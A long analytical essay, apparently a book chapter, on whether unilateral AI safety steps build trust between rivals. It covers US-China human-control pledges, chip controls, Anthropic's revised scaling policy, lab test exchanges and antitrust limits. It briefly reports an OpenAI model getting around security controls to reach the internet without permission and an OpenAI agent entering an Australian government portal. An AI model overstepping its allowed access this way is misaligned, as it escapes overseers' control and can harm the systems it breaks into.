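American officials had been working towards something like this for at least a year. Before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, the press reported that they would announce a nuclear pledge, but they agreed only to hold talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, twelve days after Dean's invitation, and produced no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. In July China suspended arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

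China took about 27 months to respond to the joint paper and six months to respond to Dean. Its response was a negotiated sentence rather than a promise of its own.

The American promise almost certainly supplied the subject and most of the wording of the sentence, but it is much more doubtful that it changed what Chinese leaders believed about the United States. China had already said in a December 2021 paper that weapons using AI should always remain under human control, so it gave up little by agreeing to the sentence. Xi also had a reason to steady the relationship, because Trump was about to return to office and had threatened heavy tariffs. China's main concession may have been agreeing to anything about nuclear weapons with the United States, four months after breaking off talks on them.

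The Lima sentence is also narrower than the promise that Dean had asked China to match. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm. He had no authority to launch missiles. His job was to inform the people who did, and the Lima sentence would allow a government to give that job to a machine.

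| Text | What people must control | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| British, French and American paper, July 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Not a party |
| American Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Not a party |
| Political declaration, November 2023 version | Senior oversight of the most consequential military uses, with no mention of nuclear weapons | Did not endorse |
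| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Nearly the same as the July 2022 paper | Did not endorse |
| Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026, as the United States described it | "Major" military operations, perhaps all military decisions | Its own account mentions only AI in general |

China has long preferred a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which it made in 1964. In 2024 it proposed that the five main nuclear powers make the same promise to each other. The United States has refused, partly because its allies rely on the threat of American nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack. As with weapons in space, each side has offered the promise that requires it to give up the least. They could agree on human control of nuclear weapons because it required little of either side.

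Biden had nine weeks left in office when he met Xi in Lima, so the promise gave little indication of what the next president would do. Patell and Guest raise this problem about signals from governments that change hands.

### The summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the visit and concluded that they meant different things by "strategic stability". The Americans presented a set of deals, while the Chinese presented a doctrine for the relationship. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". The two leaders apparently also reached some understanding on AI, because in July the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to put their "important consensus" into practice (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*, 2026).

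Many people in China attributed the American interest in talks to fear rather than goodwill. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. Collins described how the Reagan administration had interpreted Gorbachev's concessions in much the same way. An invitation to talk requires so little sacrifice that it does not do much to disprove such an explanation.

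The two governments negotiated the September agreement together, so neither made a unilateral initiative. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. They then published nearly identical texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, promised another exchange by the end of November, and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the American text calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

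Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI agreement as one of the eight, which also include two giant pandas for a zoo in Atlanta. The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but that agreement is not on the list.

The incident channel resembles the hotline of 1963, another negotiated measure that required almost nothing of either side. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that it is unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel would also depend on the other side answering. In February 2023, soon after the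 United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be useful, since each side might copy a good test from the other at no loss to itself. But it does not address the problem faced by the two companies in our first example. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

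The two governments may not share a common vocabulary. Before the September talks, Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected them to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (quoted in Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The short texts the two governments published that month do not define "model" or "incident".

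### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement in three ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

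These would be very different rules. The first would apply to a drone choosing a target or a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile, where a person may be too slow to help. The last would allow a general to order an attack and then let machines choose every target.

*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), China's official account, published by its embassy in Sierra Leone, does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi says the two countries should prevent the security risks of AI and ensure that it is "always under human control". He had said almost the same in Washington two months earlier, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xi may well have agreed to more in private, but a promise that only one side has described is easy to reinterpret. Even though the American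 and Soviet governments published their promises in 1991, they later disagreed about what "central storage" meant.

Human involvement is also a weak requirement if people simply approve what a machine recommends. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after the system misidentified them as missiles. The crews were involved in both decisions but had seconds to act and had learned to trust the system. A useful agreement would have to specify how much time and information the person gets, or whether they can realistically refuse. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

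Russia had not matched the Lima promise when Biden left office. Trump, Xi and President Putin held their first three-way talks on the day of the Shenzhen meeting and discussed nuclear arms, an obvious opportunity to extend the promise to Russia. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) described the occasion as potentially either a pivot in world history or a quickly forgotten photo opportunity.

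### Chips, distillation and guardrails

While the two governments were agreeing on human control, they were restricting each other's access to technology. On 7 October 2022, three weeks before the Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration imposed sweeping limits on advanced chip sales to China. On 2 December 2024, 16 days after the Lima meeting, it extended the limits to a kind of memory that AI chips need and restricted sales to about 140 more companies, most of them Chinese. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

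The Trump administration tightened the rules again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne reports that the new limits cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said that the best chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

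The two countries also argue about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, 16 days before Trump received Xi at the White House, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique.

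Three weeks after Xi's visit, China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), these would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreign customers using them through a website or an app. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. That may be true, but such measures are hard to interpret because a government could restrict exports to prevent misuse, to preserve a lead, or for both reasons.

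In September Trump agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He called fears that AI could threaten humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States. Each side treated warnings about AI as a way to help the other, a mirror image Osgood would have recognised. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump again rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

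Xi gave up little by taking a position that sounds more cooperative. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it would probably gain from any rule that slowed American companies, whatever its intentions. The United States would probably also have gained from the halt in the production of nuclear material that it proposed in 1964.

Chip controls are expensive for the country that imposes them, because its companies lose sales, so a Chinese official trying to judge American intentions would learn more from them than from the promise about nuclear weapons. But the controls mainly show that the United States is determined to stay ahead. That does not make it an exploitative type, because a government that wants a lead might expect to use it carefully. Bessent made roughly this argument when he said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models,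 and that the agreement on human control had nothing to do with competition. He was right that the two policies are compatible, but the reason is that the agreement does not restrain the AI race.

### Trust or cheap talk

The case that these steps build trust rests mostly on the routines they could create. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms might make stability more durable than the leaders' personal diplomacy could (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Officials who meet regularly can learn how the other side tests its models, and they have someone to ask about a strange event before they assume it was an attack. The subject also survived a change of American president, which gives this view some support. Trump could have dropped human control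 as Biden's idea, but two years after Lima his Treasury secretary was presenting a broader version as a major achievement.

Sceptics can answer that every step so far has required almost no sacrifice. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described Xi's visit to Washington as marked "more by pomp than substance". Nearly every exploitative government would make the same promises, so by the reasoning in Kydd's model these promises should barely change a rival's mind.

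The sceptics have the better argument about trust. But a non-binding statement can still be useful when two sides want the same thing, and both want to avoid a nuclear war started by a software error. A shared promise gives officers in both countries a reason to object if someone proposes automating too much. It may also make it easier for each side to ask about the other's warning systems, which the Lima sentence doesn't cover.

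The incident channel could eventually carry a more informative signal. Suppose an AI agent built by a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's network, and Beijing warned Washington before anyone in the United States had noticed. The warning would embarrass the company, reveal something about what its model could do, and invite demands for compensation. A government that wanted to exploit the United States would be more tempted to stay quiet and hope that nobody traced the break-in. Such an incident is quite likely, since an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal in June 2026. Neither Beijing nor Washington has said that it would have to report one.

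## Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers, 2023–2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause work on more capable models if its safeguards fell short. Unlike the promises that Washington and Beijing exchanged, this one could have required an AI company to slow down. Anthropic hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies, and eleven companies did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise because it did not want to hold back while its rivals carried on.

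### The promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if a model was about to reach a new danger threshold, it would pause training and releases until the matching safeguards were ready. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon needed stronger filters and better protection against theft. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the promise as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

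The promise had an escape clause from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, explains that the 2023 clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. From October 2024, the clause also covered a much more ordinary situation. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, but it would then have to press the US government to regulate the danger.

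Patell and Guest would call this "tying hands". The promise required little of Anthropic in 2023, when its models were far from the higher thresholds, and would become burdensome only when a model reached one. It bound Anthropic only weakly, though, because the company itself judged whether a model had crossed a threshold and could rewrite the policy with its board's approval.

### What rivals copied

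Anthropic (2026) said, when announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, that it had hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies competed to have better safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies with such frameworks in all. California, New York and the European Union later wrote parts of these frameworks into law.

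Anthropic's policy was the first of its kind, so it probably influenced most of the others, but there were other influences. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had developed the idea and was promoting it to the industry. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to promise to publish similar policies. A company that published one the following winter may have been responding to the governments rather than to Anthropic.

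A developer can copy a framework without giving up much, because thresholds are easy to write down and the company chooses where to set them. Building the safeguards takes more effort, and a few companies did follow Anthropic in building similar filters against biological weapons. Halting a valuable model would be the largest sacrifice. Before 2026, none of these companies, including Anthropic, seems to have stopped training a model because its framework required it.

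The number of frameworks is therefore poor evidence that the rivals were inclined to cooperate. A developer that intended to exploit its rivals would publish one too, because it would please regulators and require no serious sacrifice for years. The anti-satellite pledge had a similar weakness, since most of the countries that joined had no tests to give up.

### Version 3.0

The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic has revised it several times since, and the quotations here come from version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It hopes to advance the industry-wide measures by example and by lobbying, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

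Anthropic describes pausing alone as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is partly right. In the earlier example of ten risky developers, a developer that holds back alone lowers the total risk by only about 4 percentage points. The rest of Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers. Anthropic's critics dispute this claim, and a rival could make the same claim about itself.

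Anthropic also gave two practical reasons. First, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Second, a single company seemed unable to reach the higher levels. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

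The timing suggests how much pressure the old thresholds had created. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published the sabotage risk report it had promised for models at that level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one.

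Anthropic has made modest commitments that it keeps regardless of what its rivals do. It will maintain at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because competitors' models are dangerous too, it must explain how theirs compare, explain what it has done to encourage regulation, and get its board's approval. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It has met some of them, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it completed one, an automated method of finding holes in its filters, about three months early.

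### Commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains a narrower version of the pause promise. Two of its three commitments concern "highly capable" models. Roughly, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has doubled the rate of AI progress.

| What Anthropic must believe | What it will then do |
|---|---|
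| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
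| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

The table omits the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in that situation, and since April it has said explicitly that it is free to pause at any time. A rival learns nothing from that freedom, because every company has it.

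The second commitment depends on every relevant competitor, so a single careless or secretive one releases Anthropic from it. The commitment also requires strong evidence about safeguards inside other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. A rival that wants to hold Anthropic to this commitment would have to volunteer proof of its own safety.

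Commitments to match a rival also don't settle who goes first. Suppose that two developers each promise to match the other's safeguards, on a scale from 1 to 5. If both start at 2, they can keep their promises by staying there forever, and the same is true if both start at 5. The starting point therefore matters a great deal, and Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has changed its own. Under its old policy, the company started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not keep up. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

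In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to include a clause similar to Anthropic's old one, allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In February 2025 Google DeepMind had warned that it might not follow its own framework unless other developers adopted similar measures.

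These clauses make some sense for a weakest-link harm, such as a virus made with a model that anyone can download, but less sense for harms that add up, such as fraud. They are a weak threat because relaxed safeguards would hurt the public most, while the careless rival would lose only its commercial advantage.

OpenAI does not appear to have used its clause, and no competitor seems to have changed its behaviour because of it. However, the OpenAI and DeepMind clauses both appeared within seven months of Anthropic's wider escape clause, so the two companies may have copied Anthropic's exception as well as its rule.

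### Was it right to drop the promise?

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance. They describe three options for a company that can't build the required safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and then use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. It could also drop the promise openly and publish more about the dangers, which they think is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

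They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have caused a scandal, but admitting to high risk in a Risk Report will not. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. They fear that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

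Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He says the policies were supposed to push companies to build safeguards and give regulators something to copy, and that a voluntary pause was never a central aim. He regrets that the original gave such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might reach the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the required protection that fast without stopping development, perhaps for years, and he thought the prospect of stopping encouraged people to argue that no model had crossed a threshold.

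He also thinks a pause would have sent the wrong signal. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would have seen it as an opportunity rather than a warning, and Anthropic would have looked alarmist while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. He is in effect claiming that some of these companies are exploitative types. If he is right about even one capable rival, reassurance will not persuade every company to coordinate, although it might still persuade the others.

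Other people in the AI safety community felt deceived. One critic said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Others said people had chosen careers partly because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. Critics also argued that a company is not really committed if it can change the commitment at will. Karnofsky answered that he had begun pressing for the new version in February 2025, so the change had taken a year of hard work.

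Karnofsky has the better argument about what one company could achieve alone, but the critics are right about the signal to rivals. A year of internal debate gives some protection against a hasty change, but it does not help a rival predict today how Anthropic will behave in three years. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic did not correct people who thought the promise was binding. If it had corrected them, it would have lost some trust in 2023 but probably kept more in 2026.

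The commercial penalty for breaking the promise also turned out to be small. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes protests outside Anthropic's offices and public breaks with several prominent safety researchers, who had other complaints as well. But the company still held a major stock market flotation nine months after the change. A developer that binds itself with a public promise should expect rivals to notice how small this penalty was.

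### Why it was not a graduated initiative

The original policy had some of the features Osgood wanted. Anthropic announced it publicly, acted without waiting for an agreement and hoped that others would follow. But the policy named no particular response from a rival, and no response would have led Anthropic to take a larger step. The requirements rose with the abilities of Anthropic's own models, so even if every competitor had ignored the policy, Anthropic would still have had to adopt the same expensive safeguards at the next threshold, unless it used the escape clause.

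The steps were also badly spaced. Anthropic found the third safety level manageable, but meeting the levels above it might have meant stopping development for years. In Kydd's model, following a small step with a much larger one favors a side that plans to exploit the other's cooperation. An initiator following Osgood's strategy would have put the third level into effect, named two or three things that OpenAI or Google might do in return, and made the fourth level depend on whether they did.

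The "race to the top" differs from GRIT in that Amodei is trying to change what rivals gain from being careful, whereas Osgood wanted to change what they believed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when somebody joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

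That could help even in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs given earlier, a developer gets 4 for racing against a restrained rival and 3 for joining it in restraint. Suppose that holding back also brings in recruits and customers worth *b*. If *b* is more than 1, the developer would rather join a restrained rival than exploit it, so the game becomes an assurance game. If *b* is more than 2, it should hold back even if the rival races. A reputation for safety is probably worth enough to make rivals copy a practice that is easy to adopt, but it is much less likely to justify a long delay to a leading model.

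Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead rivals about the practice's value. He also objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to influence its rivals, which makes them race too. Amodei accepts part of the second objection. He says that the leading company has the most power to improve other companies' practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

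### Swapping tests and removing skills

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual filters relaxed, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

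The two companies arranged this exchange in advance, so neither had to go first. Each took a small risk, because its competitor could publish embarrassing findings. In return, each got better evidence than the other's word, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988 when they measured each other's nuclear explosions. But the exchange covered models that were already public, so it showed nothing about the companies' more powerful unreleased models. No other developer took part in that round.

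In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that the model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%, while its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. That is a real sacrifice for a company whose customers include programmers who test their own defences, but the model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

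Moonshot released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, on 4 November, so outsiders can check the lower score, but they can't test the version that would have scored 90.5%. People who download the model can also try to train the missing skills back in.

No other developer seems to have made a similar cut in response, although six weeks is a short time for a change that has to happen during training. Moonshot had not asked anyone to follow. It may also have had its own government in mind, because China had proposed export controls on AI a week earlier and listed preventing misuse among their aims.

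### Outside evaluators and a delay

The exchange that came closest to GRIT began on 12 September 2026. In his first essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and he asked other developers to do the same. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match the commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything.

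This step was harder to take than publishing a framework, because a company with something to hide would not want critics working alongside its staff. It also makes later steps easier to verify. Altman's reply used Anthropic's own formula, so the essay almost certainly determined what he offered, but it may not have made him willing to offer it. He said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, and the company had a troubling incident of its own. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

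Both companies also had commercial reasons to look responsible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The leader of a race benefits if everyone slows down together. But a leader also gives up more by slowing down, and Karnofsky had argued that an offer of a draw is most credible from the side that is winning. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would involve sacrifices.

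Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January or later, and was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. This is a smaller version of the two-month delay in the example of the two developers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as the evaluators now working inside Anthropic. A rival can't see whether Anthropic is training a model, so it would have to rely on evaluators like these to confirm the delay.

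Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, but rumours had also circulated all weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise is weak evidence of the delay's cost. Six weeks could matter a great deal when leading developers release new models every few months.

OpenAI replied within hours. Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the industry adopt shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but they did not propose a matching delay by OpenAI. As in 1991, it is not obvious who went first. The Chinese edition of InfoQ, a technology news service, notes that the essay appeared on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, so OpenAI may have planned to publish something that day anyway. It also notes that Anthropic had credited OpenAI with assessing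 the risks of its internal training and use of models since the summer.

Amodei took two steps in 11 weeks, the second larger than the first, and called them unilateral. He also began with a 14-day waiting period, although he thinks the right length is 60 to 90 days. He has not linked the two periods. He wants legislators to impose the longer one on everyone, and Anthropic has not promised to move to 30 days if a competitor starts its own 14-day wait.

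### What competitors may agree

Unlike governments, companies are limited by competition law in what they may agree with rivals. In the United States the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between leading developers to delay model releases could be treated as one. A safety motive may not be enough to justify such a pact. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected this as a defence.

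A company that decides alone to delay a model has made no agreement with anyone. If a competitor sees the announcement and independently decides to do the same, that is normally lawful too, although a court may infer a secret agreement if there is other evidence of one. Parallel unilateral steps therefore carry less legal risk than a pact, which gives developers a practical reason to consider Osgood's method.

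But the method carries antitrust risk, because it depends on inviting a rival to respond. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of inviting its only competitor to collude. Its chief executive had told investors on a public call that Valassis would stop fighting for the competitor's customers, but would return to a price war if the competitor did not do the same. "We will extend our delay if you begin one" is a similar conditional offer, though regulators might treat safety differently from prices. A developer would face less legal risk if it announced its own delay without conditions. Rivals might still reciprocate, since the students in Lindskold and Finch's experiment cooperated more after an unconditional note than after a conditional one.

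In September, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. The European Union could not easily grant a similar waiver. Constantin explains that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that it has since created informal protection for standards agreed among competitors only in the area of sustainability. Companies there have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal, and when Amodei made his request, none had asked the EU for clearance to coordinate on AI safety.

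## Proposals for a first step between AI rivals

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because its rivals might continue, and the promises the United States and China exchanged did not slow either country. Some researchers have tried to design first steps that would achieve more. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They define powerful AI as systems that outperform people at most or all mental tasks.

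### Reassuring a rival that may lose the race

Patell and Guest want to prevent a war. Another government might believe that AI was about to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, which would let the country get its way in every field indefinitely. That government might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. It is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but a government could go to war over a mistaken belief.

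The proposal does not require the United States to slow down. Katzke and Futerman want both powers to cooperate to control superintelligence instead of racing to it, while Patell and Guest assume that the United States may win the race and try to make that result less frightening. Such reassurance could still affect the race, because a party's willingness to hold back depends partly on what it would lose by doing so alone, and a rival that expects to survive defeat has less to lose. In the earlier example, where a party needed two-thirds confidence in its rival, halving the loss from holding back alone would lower the requirement to one-half.

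The reassurance does not have to be complete. Suppose, with invented figures, that a preventive war would do the rival 30 units of harm and that losing its independence would do it 200. The rival then has a reason to attack if it puts the chance of losing its independence above 30/200, or 15%. Say it thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it. These multiply to about 22%, so it attacks. If American steps lowered the last figure to 40%, the product would be about 14% and the rival would wait, even though it still seriously doubted American intentions. The reassurance may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

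Patell and Guest tell Americans who dislike making concessions that the United States would benefit from avoiding such a war. It is harder to explain why the government should make the promise when companies are building the AI. Patell and Guest answer that the government buys from those companies, and that foreign governments may not distinguish the companies from the government anyway. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing might therefore draw conclusions about the United States from a company's restraint or recklessness.

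### Changes in power and intentions

The United States would have to keep its promise even after becoming far stronger than when it made it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, and it makes most of the costly signals described earlier ineffective.

Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 by dominating its rival, a restrained one would gain nothing, and either would lose 30 in a preventive war. A sunk cost, like the plain payment discussed earlier, would not prove that the government was restrained. If the sunk cost were 40, a restrained government would refuse it because it would lose only 30 in a war, but an aggressive one would accept it because it expected to gain 100 afterwards. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

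Tying hands could work in principle, because a penalty of 100 or more for breaking the promise would make even an aggressive government keep it. Both types of government would then behave the same way, so the rival would not have to work out which type it faced, as it must in Kydd's model. But the usual penalty is a damaged reputation, which is unlikely to amount to 100 for a country that no longer needs anyone's goodwill.

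A reducible cost could be a deposit that the United States gets back only if it keeps its promise. This does not depend on voters or allies getting angry about a broken promise, but the deposit has to be large enough. If AI makes the American economy many times bigger, even a deposit that seems enormous today may be too small by the time it matters.

Patell and Guest call the other difficulty the type shift problem. Signals from one government already reveal little about the next, and AI makes this worse because officials may change their minds once they have power that nobody has had before. Regular diplomacy helps a little because it keeps the evidence up to date, but private assurances are weak evidence because a government can give them whether or not it means them.

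### Giving up the option

The surest way to reassure a rival would be to make an attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or that refuses to use those abilities even when its operator orders it to.

Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Users often get AI models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and a system limited to harmless research might still make discoveries with military uses. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. Forcing every successor to keep the limits would create another danger, because people might be unable to correct a mistake in them later.

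Patell and Guest also consider weapons that would work only after an enemy attacked, and a switch that would cut the power to important American military data centres if the United States struck first. Both would need a machine to determine whether an attack had occurred, and each side would have a motive to deceive it. By contrast, a missile that disabled itself over a particular country would need to determine only its own location.

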